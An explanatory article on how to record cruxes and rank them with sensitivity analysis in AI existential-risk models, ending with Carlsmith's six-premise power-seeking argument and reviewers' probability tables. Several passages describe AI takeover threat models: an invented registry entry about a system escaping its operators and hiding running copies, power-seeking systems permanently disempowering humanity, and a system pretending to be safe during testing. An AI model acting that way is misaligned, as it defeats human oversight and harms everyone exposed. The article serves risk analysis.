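# Cruxes and sensitivity analysis in AI risk models

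## What a crux is and what a registry records

Researchers, forecasters and policy analysts who study artificial intelligence (AI) often estimate the probability that it will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, a number many of them call p(doom). Their estimates vary widely. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a 2023 study in which the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1% and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. Individual estimates can differ even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has estimated 99%, while the prominent machine learning researcher Yann LeCun considers the probability effectively zero.

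One way to understand such a gap is to break each estimate into the narrower judgements behind it and look for cruxes, the judgements that would change the overall estimate if settled. A registry of cruxes is a maintained list that records a precise statement of each crux, a range of views with their sources, and the crux's place in a model of the risk.

### What a single probability leaves out

A risk model is an explicit set of events and dependencies from which an analyst calculates the probability of a stated bad outcome. A very small one might have three events: by 2100, developers build AI powerful enough to overpower humanity; people lose control of it; and a catastrophe follows. The analyst estimates the probability of each event given the ones before it, then multiplies the three probabilities.

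Suppose Ana gives these events 90%, 10% and 50%, and Ben gives them 30%, 30% and 50%. Both arrive at 4.5%, because their disagreements about the first two events cancel. Anyone who sees only the totals will think that Ana and Ben agree. If developers then build such a system, Ana's estimate rises to 5% and Ben's to 15%.

Two people with very different totals can also agree about most of the model. In the 2023 study, both groups gave a roughly 90% chance that AI would outperform human thinking in nearly all economically relevant domains by 2100. The difference between their totals of 0.1% and 25% therefore had to come from later steps in the chain.

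A single probability also mixes randomness with ignorance. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) uses the example of a die, where randomness is not knowing which face will come up and ignorance is not knowing what is on the faces. Lohn argues that ignorance dominates in AI risk because there is no history of repeated AI catastrophes from which to estimate a frequency.

### A test with numbers in it

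Aryeh Englander, in *List your AI X-Risk cruxes!*, asked readers of an online forum to write down their cruxes and gave them a definition to work with. A proposition is a crux for a person if

- the person thinks there is at least a 5% chance that it is true,
- the person thinks there is at least a 5% chance that it is false, and
- the person's estimate of the risk would shift by at least 5% depending on which it is.

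A quantity can be a crux too, such as the year human-level AI arrives. The person picks a cut-off and compares arrival before it with arrival after it. Several propositions can also form a crux together even if none of them is one alone. One respondent gave 85% to the claim that a handful of new insights would overcome most of language models' limitations, and 92% to the claim that scale alone could substitute for some of those insights. If the first claim were false, the respondent's median date for strong AI would be a few years later, and if both were false, it could be ten or more years later.

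The third condition causes trouble for anyone whose total is low. Read as percentage points, which is the natural reading, it cannot be met at 0.1%. Let *q* be the probability that the proposition is true, *r*₁ the risk if it is true and *r*₀ the risk if it is false. A consistent person's total is then

total = *q* × *r*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *r*₀.

Neither term can exceed the total. With a total of 0.1% and *q* at its minimum of 5%, *r*₁ can be at most 0.1% ÷ 5%, or 2%. The same limit applies to *r*₀ if the risk is higher when the proposition is false. The largest possible shift is therefore two percentage points. This means the median sceptic of 2023 has no cruxes, whatever they believe about AI. The total has to reach 0.25% before any proposition can qualify as a crux.

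This result is odd because a move from 0.1% to 2% multiplies the risk by twenty. Englander offered the 5% figures only "for concreteness", in an informal request. The problem is easy to fix by recording both conditional estimates, the risk if the crux is true and the risk if it is false, so that readers can see the difference and the ratio.

A harder problem is that the test covers one person's doubts, while much of the interest is in disagreements between people. An assumption can be important, uncertain or disputed without being all three. Every forecast of AI catastrophe assumes that factories will go on making computer chips. This assumption is important, because the risk would mostly vanish without chips, but hardly anyone doubts it. Which company will first build human-level AI is very uncertain, but someone who expects all of them to make the same mistakes would not change their risk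 estimate on learning the answer. A proposition can also be disputed when nobody is uncertain about it. Suppose one person is 99% sure that humanity could recover from losing control of an AI system, and another is 99% sure that it could not. Neither meets Englander's 5% conditions, but the proposition may still account for most of the difference between their risk estimates.

LeCun and Yampolskiy come close to this case. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) compares the two men's arguments from separate interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about forecasts and causes, such as how fast AI capabilities will advance and whether people could recover from failures.

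In a registry, a crux is a proposition or quantity that is uncertain or disputed and whose resolution would noticeably change someone's estimate of the risk.

### How people find cruxes

Military planners faced a similar problem decades ago. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), from the American research institute RAND, sets out a procedure for the US Army that starts from an existing plan and works backwards to what the planners must have believed about the world. It defines an assumption as important if its negation would lead to significant changes in the plan. "Our long-range weapons will be militarily effective" is important by this definition, but "The Army will fight combined with the forces of other nations" is not, because the plan would stay the same if the Army fought alone. An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event would make it fail within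 the planning horizon. Dewar and colleagues note that without a horizon, every assumption is vulnerable.

Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, replaced "important" with "load-bearing" and used a dinner for two to illustrate "load-bearing" and "vulnerable". The assumption that the guest is available is load-bearing for any such dinner. It may be very vulnerable on a first date but is fairly safe on a spouse's birthday. The two terms correspond roughly to Englander's conditions, but the RAND method requires only that a failure be plausible and needs no estimate of its probability.

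The method's most useful lesson for AI risk is to look for unstated assumptions. When Dewar and colleagues read a draft of the Army's future doctrine and interviewed its developers, they found 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and 8 implicit. Of the examples they published, they judged only the implicit ones arguably important. Arguments about AI also have many unstated premises. Koçak and colleagues used several language models to break down 1,943 conclusions from the Fridman interviews, and 76% rested on at least one premise the speaker never stated. Speakers nearly always stated their facts and forecasts but left out about 40% of their definitions and value judgements. The language models inferred the missing premises, although human coders checked the extracted arguments for a sample of 30 speakers.

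Two cooperative people can find such premises by talking. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches a method for this called double crux. The pair starts with a statement A that they disagree about and defines its terms. They then look for a statement B that they also disagree about, such that the person who believes A would drop it if B were false, and the other would accept A if B were true. In CFAR's example, A is that middle-school students should wear uniforms, and B is that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothing. CFAR advises each person to list their own cruxes alone before comparing, so that neither anchors on the other's thinking. If B is still too vague to check, the pair looks for a statement C that B depends on in the same way.

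In *Double Crux*, Sabien considers the pair successful once they accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about B. Sabien also acknowledges that the method had not yet been formally studied. The method fits probabilities imperfectly, since a person who would go from 25% to 15% on learning B has a crux but has not changed sides. A shared crux may also be hard to find. In the 2023 study, the concerned group's strongest cruxes were mostly about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. A registry can hold both lists as long as each entry shows whose crux it is.

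In 2022 the researcher Vael Gates held structured interviews with around 100 AI experts, presenting standard arguments for existential risk and asking for their views. Field transcribed 42 of the interviews, used a language model to extract the main objections, and rewrote the top nine as statements for a survey of 111 experts. One was "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), safety researchers averaged 1.3 and academics 2.9. This difference is good evidence of a dispute, though the sample was modest. About one in ten of the people Field invited replied, and only about a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers. The ratings do not show that the statement is a crux, because they do not measure how much a different answer would change anyone's estimate of the risk.

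### The fields of an entry

An analyst needs a standard form for recording each candidate crux, whichever method produced it. The entry in the right-hand column below is invented, including its interviewees and figures.

| Field | What to record | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Precise statement | A sentence that people on both sides would judge true or false in the same way | If an AI system escapes its operators' control and does at least $10 billion of damage, people will regain control of every running copy within a year |
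| Time frame | The period that the statement covers | Escapes before 1 January 2050 |
| Range, and whose it is | The values that people give, and who gave them | Three sceptics: 90% to 97%. Three concerned researchers: 40% to 70% |
| Evidence | The main grounds on each side | For: operators contained smaller escapes. Against: a more capable system could hide copies before anyone noticed |
| Model event | The event in the risk model whose probability the crux changes | "People fail to regain control, given that they lost it" |
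| Dependence on other cruxes | Which other answers would change this one | The speed of AI progress: a faster rise leaves less time to respond |
| What would resolve it | An observation that would settle the matter or shift it | An escape of this size. Until then, exercises in which one team hides running copies and another hunts for them |
| Date of revision | When somebody last checked the entry | 1 October 2026 |

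A crux needs a precise statement because loose wording can both create disagreements and hide them. Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst in the 1950s, whose colleagues had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report but turned out to mean anything from 20% to 80%. To prevent such confusion, the 2023 study defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. Time frames need to be precise too. One person who replied to Englander suspected that many low estimates are low because their holders are thinking only of the first few years after human-level AI arrives.

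The entry has to state whose range it is, because disagreement between people is different from one person's uncertainty. In the invented entry, "90% to 97%" covers single estimates from three sceptics and doesn't show how confident each is in their own number.

The dependence field is the easiest to leave blank. Koçak and colleagues separate root disagreements from derivative ones, which would disappear if the parties resolved the root. If the sceptics and the concerned researchers disagree about regaining control only because they disagree about the speed of AI progress, an analyst who treats these as two independent cruxes counts one disagreement twice. Even specialists find this field hard to fill in. Rosenberg and colleagues write that they do not know how strongly their own crux questions correlate, and so cannot tell how people would react to learning several answers at once.

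The resolution field can use what Dewar and colleagues call a signpost, an event or threshold that clearly indicates that an assumption has become more or less vulnerable. The hide-and-hunt exercise in the table is a signpost. If a team repeatedly failed to find the hidden copies, the sceptics would have a reason to lower their numbers, although the result would not settle the crux. Some cruxes have no signposts because they depend on definitions or values, and the field should record this. Koçak and colleagues found that the podcast guests' disagreements about existential risk came mainly from forecasts and causal claims, which evidence can support or weaken.

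The table deliberately has no field for how much the crux matters. In the invented entry, the probability that people fail to regain control runs from 3% to 60%. If catastrophe follows whenever they fail, the probability of catastrophe runs from 1.5% to 30% for someone who puts the chance of a large escape at 50%, and from 0.03% to 0.6% for someone who puts it at 1%. The entry is the same in both cases, so an analyst has to calculate the crux's importance from the whole model and recalculate it whenever another input changes.

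## How sensitivity analysis ranks cruxes

To find out how much a crux matters, an analyst changes its value in the risk model and sees how far the result moves. Calculations of this kind are called sensitivity analysis. Some take a few minutes by hand, and others need thousands of runs on a computer. They also measure different things, such as how far one person's estimate could move, where the gap between two people's estimates comes from, or how much knowing the answer would be worth to someone making a decision.

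The model has three inputs. The probability that developers build advanced AI by some fixed date is *a*. The probability that this AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, is *b*. The probability that a misaligned AI takes over is *c*. The risk is

*P* = *a* × *b* × *c*.

The base values are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, so the base result is 4.8%.

### Changing one input at a time

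The simplest method is to set each input in turn to the lowest and then the highest value in its range, keep the others at their base values, and record the result each time. A tornado diagram shows the results as bars, with the widest at the top. In the version below, each block stands for about 0.6 percentage points.

| Input | Range | Result at low end | Below 4.8% | Above 4.8% | Result at high end |
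|---|---|---:|---:|:---|---|
| *c*: it takes over | 0.05 to 0.5 | 1.2% | ██████ | ████████████ | 12.0% |
| *b*: it is misaligned | 0.1 to 0.6 | 1.6% | █████ | ████████ | 9.6% |
| *a*: developers build it | 0.6 to 0.9 | 3.6% | ██ | █ | 5.4% |

The bar for *c* is 10.8 points wide, compared with 8 points for *b* and 1.8 points for *a*. This suggests that debating takeover and misalignment would narrow the estimate more than debating whether advanced AI will arrive.

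Tornado diagrams are common in health economics. YHEC's *Tornado diagram* (2016), a glossary entry from a consultancy in that field, describes the two ends of each bar as "plausible but extreme values". The method needs few runs of the model; three inputs take only seven, including the base case. The results are also easy to interpret, because if only one input has changed, it must have caused the change in the result.

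The widths depend on the base values as well as the ranges. Suppose the analyst lowers the base value of *b* from 0.3 to 0.15 and keeps every range the same. The bar for *b* is still 8 points wide, but the bar for *c* shrinks to 5.4 points, because the chance of a takeover affects the result less when misalignment is less likely. This moves *b* to the top of the diagram.

### What happens when two inputs change together

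A tornado diagram also leaves out every case in which two inputs differ from their base values at once. Raising *b* alone to 0.6 adds 4.8 points to the base result, and raising *c* alone to 0.5 adds 7.2 points. Adding both effects to the base result gives 16.8%, but raising both inputs together gives 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 24%. The missing 7.2 points come from an interaction, which means that the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. It arises because the increase in *c* multiplies a larger *b*.

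A grid shows the interaction directly. Here *a* stays at 0.8 while the other two inputs vary.

| | *c* = 0.05 | *c* = 0.2 | *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *b* = 0.1 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| *b* = 0.3 | 1.2% | 4.8% | 12.0% |
| *b* = 0.6 | 2.4% | 9.6% | 24.0% |

The tornado diagram uses only the middle row and the middle column. Its results run from 1.2% to 12%, while the model can produce anything from 0.3%, with all three inputs low, to 27%, with all three high. Even the longest bar therefore understates the model's range. Grids show how pairs of inputs interact, but covering every pair takes three grids for three inputs and 190 for twenty. Even a full set of grids doesn't show what happens when three inputs change together.

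Statisticians have complained for years about analyses that vary one input at a time. Saltelli and Annoni make the argument geometrically in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. The possible values of three inputs form a cube with the base case at its centre. Moving one input at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, so all the tested points lie within a sphere that just touches the faces. That sphere fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space, and the method leaves most of the sphere's interior untested.

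In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields. Of these, 34% varied one input at a time and 41% used global methods, which vary the inputs together across their full ranges. The remaining 25% had no sensitivity analysis or did not make the method clear. Varying one input at a time is adequate if the model is linear, but the reviewers could confirm linearity for only 7% of the models. Varying one input at a time is more common in some specialties. In *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, Kozlova and Yeomans (2026) looked at 131 papers that value the flexibility to delay, expand or abandon an investment. Two thirds varied one input at a time, and only four used global methods.

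The geometric argument is about coverage, and poor coverage does not always produce a wrong ranking. In the invented model with its original base values, the tornado diagram ranks the inputs in the same order as the more thorough methods do. Its main weakness is that it doesn't show how high or low the risk could go. An analyst can easily calculate the risk at the two extreme corners when the model is a product of probabilities, and anyone who publishes a tornado diagram of such a model should at least print those two numbers beside it.

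### Splitting a disagreement between two people

A tornado diagram starts from one base estimate, so it is awkward for comparing two people. If one analyst takes the high end of every range and gets 27%, while another takes the low end of every range and gets 0.3%, the diagram doesn't directly show how much of the 26.7 percentage point gap comes from each input.

Counting in percentage points gives no single answer. Start with the low analyst's values and replace them with the high analyst's, one at a time:

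| Order of replacement | Due to *a* | Due to *b* | Due to *c* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *a*, then *b*, then *c* | 0.15 points | 2.25 points | 24.3 points |
| *c*, then *b*, then *a* | 9 points | 15 points | 2.7 points |

The disagreement about whether developers will build advanced AI accounts for less than 1% of the gap in one order and about a third of it in the other, and neither order is more correct.

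Ratios avoid this problem. The high estimate is 90 times the low one, and

90 = 1.5 × 6 × 10,

where 1.5 is the ratio between the analysts' values for *a*, 6 is the ratio for *b* and 10 is the ratio for *c*. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log 90 = log 1.5 + log 6 + log 10.

Each input's share of the disagreement is its logarithm divided by log 90. The shares are 9% for *a*, 40% for *b* and 51% for *c*, whatever order the analyst uses.

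The percentages make sense only when the differences point the same way. Ana and Ben, the invented pair, both arrived at 4.5%, but the ratio of their estimates is 3 for whether developers will build a powerful enough AI and 1/3 for whether people will lose control of it. The two ratios multiply to 1, whose logarithm is zero, so there is no total to divide into shares. The ratios are still informative, and an analyst should report them whenever some of the differences cancel. The method also fails if someone gives an input a probability of exactly zero, because zero has no logarithm, so an analyst given an estimate of "effectively zero" has to ask for a nonzero number.

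Log scales are good for explaining why two people disagree, but they can exaggerate how much the disagreement matters in practice when both estimates are tiny. On a log scale, a move from 0.3% to 3% is as large as a move from 2.7% to 27%, because both multiply the risk by ten, but the second move adds nine times as many expected deaths.

### Why the ranges decide the ranking

The formula multiplies its three inputs, so if any one of them rises by 1% of its value, *P* also rises by 1%, from 4.8% to 4.848%. This holds however large or small the inputs are, so the importance of takeover in the model doesn't explain why *c* comes first.

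Measuring the same small changes in percentage points makes *c* look more important than *a*, mostly because *c* is smaller to begin with. Raising *c* by one percentage point adds 0.24 points to the risk, while raising *a* by one point adds 0.06. One point is a larger proportional change for *c*, since it is a twentieth of *c* and an eightieth of *a*.

Spider diagrams show the equality by plotting the result against the percentage change in each input, with one line per input. *Spiderplots versus Tornado Diagrams for Sensitivity Analysis* recommends using both charts in many cases, because a tornado diagram can summarise many inputs while a spider diagram gives more detail about a few. For the invented model, though, all three lines of a spider diagram coincide, so the chart cannot rank the inputs. Kozlova and Yeomans make the related complaint that inputs rarely vary by the same percentage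 in reality.

When a model multiplies its inputs and their base values are fixed, their ranking depends only on their ranges, so whoever sets the ranges has a lot of power over the ranking. If the analyst narrows the range of *c* from 0.05–0.5 to 0.1–0.3, its bar runs from 2.4% to 7.2%. That is a spread of 4.8 points, well below the 8 points for *b*, so the analysis now supports a different research agenda.

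Saltelli and colleagues warn that modellers may adjust the uncertainty in their inputs until the output looks acceptable. They add that in disputes over regulation, companies tend to inflate uncertainty and regulators tend to play it down. They advise modellers to be frank about how they arrived at their ranges. A range from a survey of many people will usually be wider than one cautious person's range, so a ranking that uses a survey range for *b* and one person's range for *c* does not compare them on the same basis.

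Sensitivity analysis cannot measure how much an assumption matters if the model leaves it out, whatever ranges the modeller chooses. The invented model has no event for a catastrophe in which people deliberately use AI as a weapon, so its sensitivity to that possibility is zero, however likely such a catastrophe is.

### Dividing up the variance

To use a global method, an analyst must specify how likely each value in a range is, as well as where the range ends. Suppose one analyst considers every value within each range equally likely and treats the three inputs as independent, so that learning one would reveal nothing about the others. The result is a distribution over probabilities of catastrophe, with a mean of 7.2% and a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points. The mean is higher than the base result because the base values of *b* and *c* are below the middle of their ranges.

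Variance, the square of the standard deviation, is a convenient measure of this spread because analysts can divide it among the inputs. The usual way to do so is with Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. The first-order index of an input *x* is

*S*ₓ = Var(E[*P* | *x*]) ÷ Var(*P*).

Here E[*P* | *x*] is the average risk when *x* is fixed and the other inputs vary. For example, if *b* is 0.1, the risk averages 2.1% across the possible values of *a* and *c*. If *b* is 0.6, it averages 12.4%. The analyst calculates this average for every value of *b*, finds the variance of the averages, and divides it by the total variance, which gives 38%. If the inputs are independent, learning the true value of *b* would remove 38% of the variance on average.

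Independent inputs that multiply together have a shortcut. For each input, let *v* be its variance divided by the square of its mean. If the values between a low end *L* and a high end *H* are equally likely, then

*v* = (*H* − *L*)² ÷ [3(*H* + *L*)²],

and the first-order index is

*S*ₓ = *v*ₓ ÷ [(1 + *v*ₐ)(1 + *v*_b)(1 + *v*_c) − 1].

The values of *v* are 0.013 for *a*, 0.170 for *b* and 0.223 for *c*, and the expression in square brackets equals 0.450. The first-order shares are therefore about 3%, 38% and 50%, which add up to about 90%. The remaining 10% comes from interactions, nearly all of it from the one between *b* and *c*.

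The total index also counts an input's interactions. It is

*T*ₓ = E[Var(*P* | all inputs except *x*)] ÷ Var(*P*),

or the share of the variance that the analyst would expect to remain after learning everything except *x*. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014) credits this index to Homma and Saltelli.

| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---:|---:|
| *a* | 3% | 4% |
| *b* | 38% | 47% |
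| *c* | 50% | 59% |

The total indices add up to more than 100% because each interaction counts once for every input that takes part in it. According to *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024), an input's two indices are equal only if it doesn't interact with the other inputs. An input with a high first-order index is a good subject for research, because learning its value alone would remove much of the variance. If an input has a low total index, as *a* does, the analyst can fix it at its average and barely change the spread of results.

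Most models are too complicated for a shortcut like this one, so analysts estimate the indices by simulation. They draw random values for every input, run the model, and repeat the process with some values held fixed and others redrawn. A standard design for both sets of indices takes *N* × (*d* + 2) runs, where *d* is the number of inputs and *N* is often in the hundreds or thousands. Three inputs and an *N* of 10,000 require 50,000 runs. A model that only multiplies its inputs can finish these quickly, but a model that takes an hour per run would need more than five years to do them one at a time.

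A ranking based on variance can understate effects that matter mainly when risk is high, though. Interactions account for only a tenth of the variance here, yet they contribute 7.2 of the 24 points when *b* and *c* are both high. Such combinations are uncommon when the inputs are independent, so they have a limited effect on the variance. Someone who mainly fears a very high risk may prefer Monte Carlo filtering, which sorts the simulated results into those above and below a threshold, such as 15%, and checks which inputs have clearly different values in the two groups.

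### When the inputs are correlated

Independence is a strong assumption for arguments about AI. Rapid progress could leave developers less time to detect misalignment and everyone else less time to stop a takeover. Anyone who expects rapid progress would then give high values to both *b* and *c*.

In the extreme case, *b* and *c* always sit at the same relative position in their ranges, so when *b* is halfway up its range, *c* is halfway up its own. The mean risk then rises from 7.2% to 8.6%, and the standard deviation rises from 4.8 to 6.6 points, because high values of *b* and *c* now always occur together.

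The Sobol indices can no longer be read as shares of the variance. The first-order indices of *b* and *c* are both 96%, because learning either one reveals the other. With 2% for *a*, the first-order indices add up to about 195%. The total indices of *b* and *c* are both zero, because neither adds any information once the analyst knows the other. An analyst who looked at only one type of index would either consider *b* nearly all-important or discard it, depending on the type.

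Statisticians have tried to extend the variance decomposition to correlated inputs. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, describe two problems with a common extension. It can give an input negative importance, ranking it below an input that has no effect. It also does not work if some combinations of values are impossible, such as a high *b* with a low *c* in the example.

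Owen and Prieur recommend the Shapley value, which economists developed for dividing what a team produces among its members. Applied to variance, the shares go by the name of Shapley effects. Imagine that the analyst learns the inputs one after another and gives each one credit for the extra variance it explains at that moment. The credit depends on the order, just as it did when one analyst's values replaced the other's. The Shapley effect is the average credit over all possible orders. In symbols, for *d* inputs,

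φⱼ = (1/*d*) × Σ [val(*u* and *j*) − val(*u*)] ÷ C(*d* − 1, |*u*|).

The sum runs over every set *u* of inputs that does not contain *j*, including the empty set. Here |*u*| is the number of inputs in *u*, and C(*d* − 1, |*u*|) is the number of such sets of that size. The value val(*u*) is the variance that the analyst can explain by knowing the inputs in *u*, so val of the empty set is zero.

In the extreme case, the Shapley effects are about 3% for *a* and 48% each for *b* and *c*. When the inputs are independent, the effects are about 4% for *a*, 42% for *b* and 54% for *c*, because each interaction is then split equally among the inputs involved. Shapley effects are never negative, and they add up to the total variance.

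One drawback of Shapley effects is that the formula needs a value for every non-empty set of inputs, which means seven sets for three inputs but more than a million for twenty. Another is that they can assign part of the variance to an input that has no effect on the result. In Owen and Prieur's example, the result depends on only one input, but a second input has a correlation of ρ with the first. The second input still receives ρ²/2 of the variance, or 32% if the correlation is 0.8. This is reasonable if the question is which facts would be informative, since knowing the second input helps predict the first. It would mislead someone who wants to know which input to change, because changing the second would not affect the result.

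For a registry, adding the common cause to the model is often better. If the two analysts disagree about both *b* and *c* because they disagree about the speed of AI progress, that one crux accounts for 91% of the gap between their estimates on the log scale.

### What an answer is worth to a decision

All of these methods rank cruxes by how much they affect an estimate, but a decision-maker may not need a better estimate. In a decision, the value of information (VOI) is how much the expected outcome improves if someone chooses after learning an answer instead of before. Forecasting researchers also use the term for a different quantity, the expected change in a belief.

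Suppose a government believes that the risk of a catastrophe is 5% and that the catastrophe would cost 100 units. It can pay 6 units for a full safeguard, which removes the whole risk. Without the safeguard, it expects to lose 5 units (5% of 100), so the safeguard is not worth buying.

Before deciding, the government can run a test for a warning sign. The test has a 20% chance of finding the sign, which would raise the estimated risk to 13%. Otherwise the estimate falls to 3%. These figures are consistent with the original estimate, because 0.2 × 13% + 0.8 × 3% = 5%.

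If the test finds the sign, the government buys the safeguard and pays 6 units instead of facing an expected loss of 13. If it does not, the government accepts an expected loss of 3. The expected cost with the test is

0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6.

The test lowers the expected loss from 5 units to 3.6, so it is worth 1.4 units. This value comes entirely from the 20% chance that the government changes its mind and saves 7 units. If the estimated risk instead falls from 5% to 3%, the test adds no value, because the government would have declined the safeguard anyway.

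The value of the test therefore also depends on the price of the safeguard. At a price of 15, even a 13% risk does not justify the purchase. At a price of 2, the government should buy the safeguard whatever the test finds. In both cases the test is worthless, because resolving the crux moves the estimate as far as before but does not change the decision. The test is most valuable at a price of 5, where the government is undecided, but even then it is worth only 1.6 units.

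*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) describes Switzerland's choice between three candidate sites for an underground nuclear waste repository. Geologists assessed the probability that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. Some uncertain factors could change this probability substantially without changing which site was best. Others had a smaller effect on the probability but were more likely to change the choice. Straub and colleagues argue that further research should concentrate on the factors that could change the choice.

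They define the value of learning an input *x* as

*V*ₓ = E[the expected utility of the best choice given *x*] − the expected utility of the best choice now.

For a risk decision, utility can be −(probability of failure × loss from failure) − (price of the chosen action). *V*ₓ is the value of learning *x* perfectly, so it is an upper limit on what a real study of *x* could be worth.

In an invented example from the same paper, a decision-maker must choose among three protection systems that cost €13 million, €15 million and €17 million. The €15 million system is best on current knowledge. Learning the strength of the cheapest system is worth the most, €459,000, even though that strength has no effect on the losses expected under the €15 million system. If the cheapest system turned out to be strong enough, the decision-maker could switch to it and save money. The cost of a failure affects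 the expected losses under all three systems, but learning it is worth only about €2,000 because it would rarely change the choice.

Straub and colleagues also find that VOI and Sobol indices agree when the penalty for acting on a wrong estimate grows with the square of the error. The value of learning an input, as a share of the value of learning every input, then equals that input's first-order Sobol index. This penalty is a reasonable assumption for a forecaster scored on squared errors, but a poor one for a government deciding whether to buy a safeguard.

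The model *P* = *a* × *b* × *c* can supply the risk in such a decision. Suppose again that the inputs are independent and all values in their ranges are equally likely, and that a full safeguard costs 6 units against a loss of 100. The mean risk of 7.2% now justifies buying the safeguard, so information has value only if it might show that the safeguard is unnecessary. Learning *a* is worth about 0.01 units, learning *b* 0.75 and learning *c* 0.93. If the price falls to 5 units, learning *a* is worth nothing, because the risk averages 5.8% even when *a* is at its lowest, which still justifies buying the safeguard.

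At a price of 15, the government would not buy the safeguard on current knowledge. Learning that *b* is as high as possible would raise the average risk only to 12.4%, and learning that *c* is as high as possible would raise it only to 13.1%. Neither would change the decision, so learning either value alone is worth nothing. But if both are high, the risk can exceed 20%, so learning both is worth about 0.2 units. A research funder who valued the cruxes one by one would reject both studies, although the pair would be worth funding at a low enough cost.

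## Carlsmith's six premises and the reviewers who disagreed

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses a model that closely resembles *P* = *a* × *b* × *c*. It splits the argument that AI could permanently take power from humanity into six premises and gives each a probability. Joe Carlsmith was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, and the foundation asked other people to review his report and give their own probabilities. Their answers are an early record of the ranges of probabilities people gave for a shared list of cruxes.

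### The argument

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) AI systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what gaining power over people would achieve. All six premises are about what happens by 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

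| Premise | In plain words | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
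| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but the note gives no new probabilities for the premises, so readers cannot tell which ones he changed.

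Carlsmith based the 65% for timelines on his own forecast of AI progress, and he invited readers to substitute theirs. He uses "incentives" broadly, so if people want tables and a factory can only make flammable ones, there is an incentive to make flammable tables. His 80% for incentives is therefore mostly a judgement that planning and strategic awareness will be necessary, or at least very helpful, for the tasks people want AI to perform. The other 20% mainly covers futures in which collections of specialised systems perform those tasks instead.

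Carlsmith thought alignment might be hard because developers select systems that behave well on some measure, without directly controlling or understanding their objectives. But he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment, unless a system successfully pretended to be safe. He gave high-impact failures 65% because, if alignment is hard and the incentives are strong, he expected less responsible developers to deploy risky systems anyway. He gave disempowerment only 40% because the threshold for a high-impact failure, a trillion dollars in damage, is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and governments could respond to such failures with new laws, recalls or bans.

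Carlsmith called these numbers unstable. He got about 1% with low-end values for every premise and about 40% with high-end values. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations came to mind.

### What the reviewers answered

The reviewers answered a standard set of questions, and the instructions in Aschenbrenner's *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021) said that short answers were fine. Carlsmith (2021) published the results with a summary table in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* and added two more reviews in 2022 and 2023. The version of the table below orders the reviewers by their stated totals. It also includes the product of each reviewer's premise probabilities, calculated for this report, which may differ from the stated total.

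| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempower­ment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for the last three together | – | – | 77% | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
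| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| *Carlsmith* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 1.7% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
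| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | – | below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

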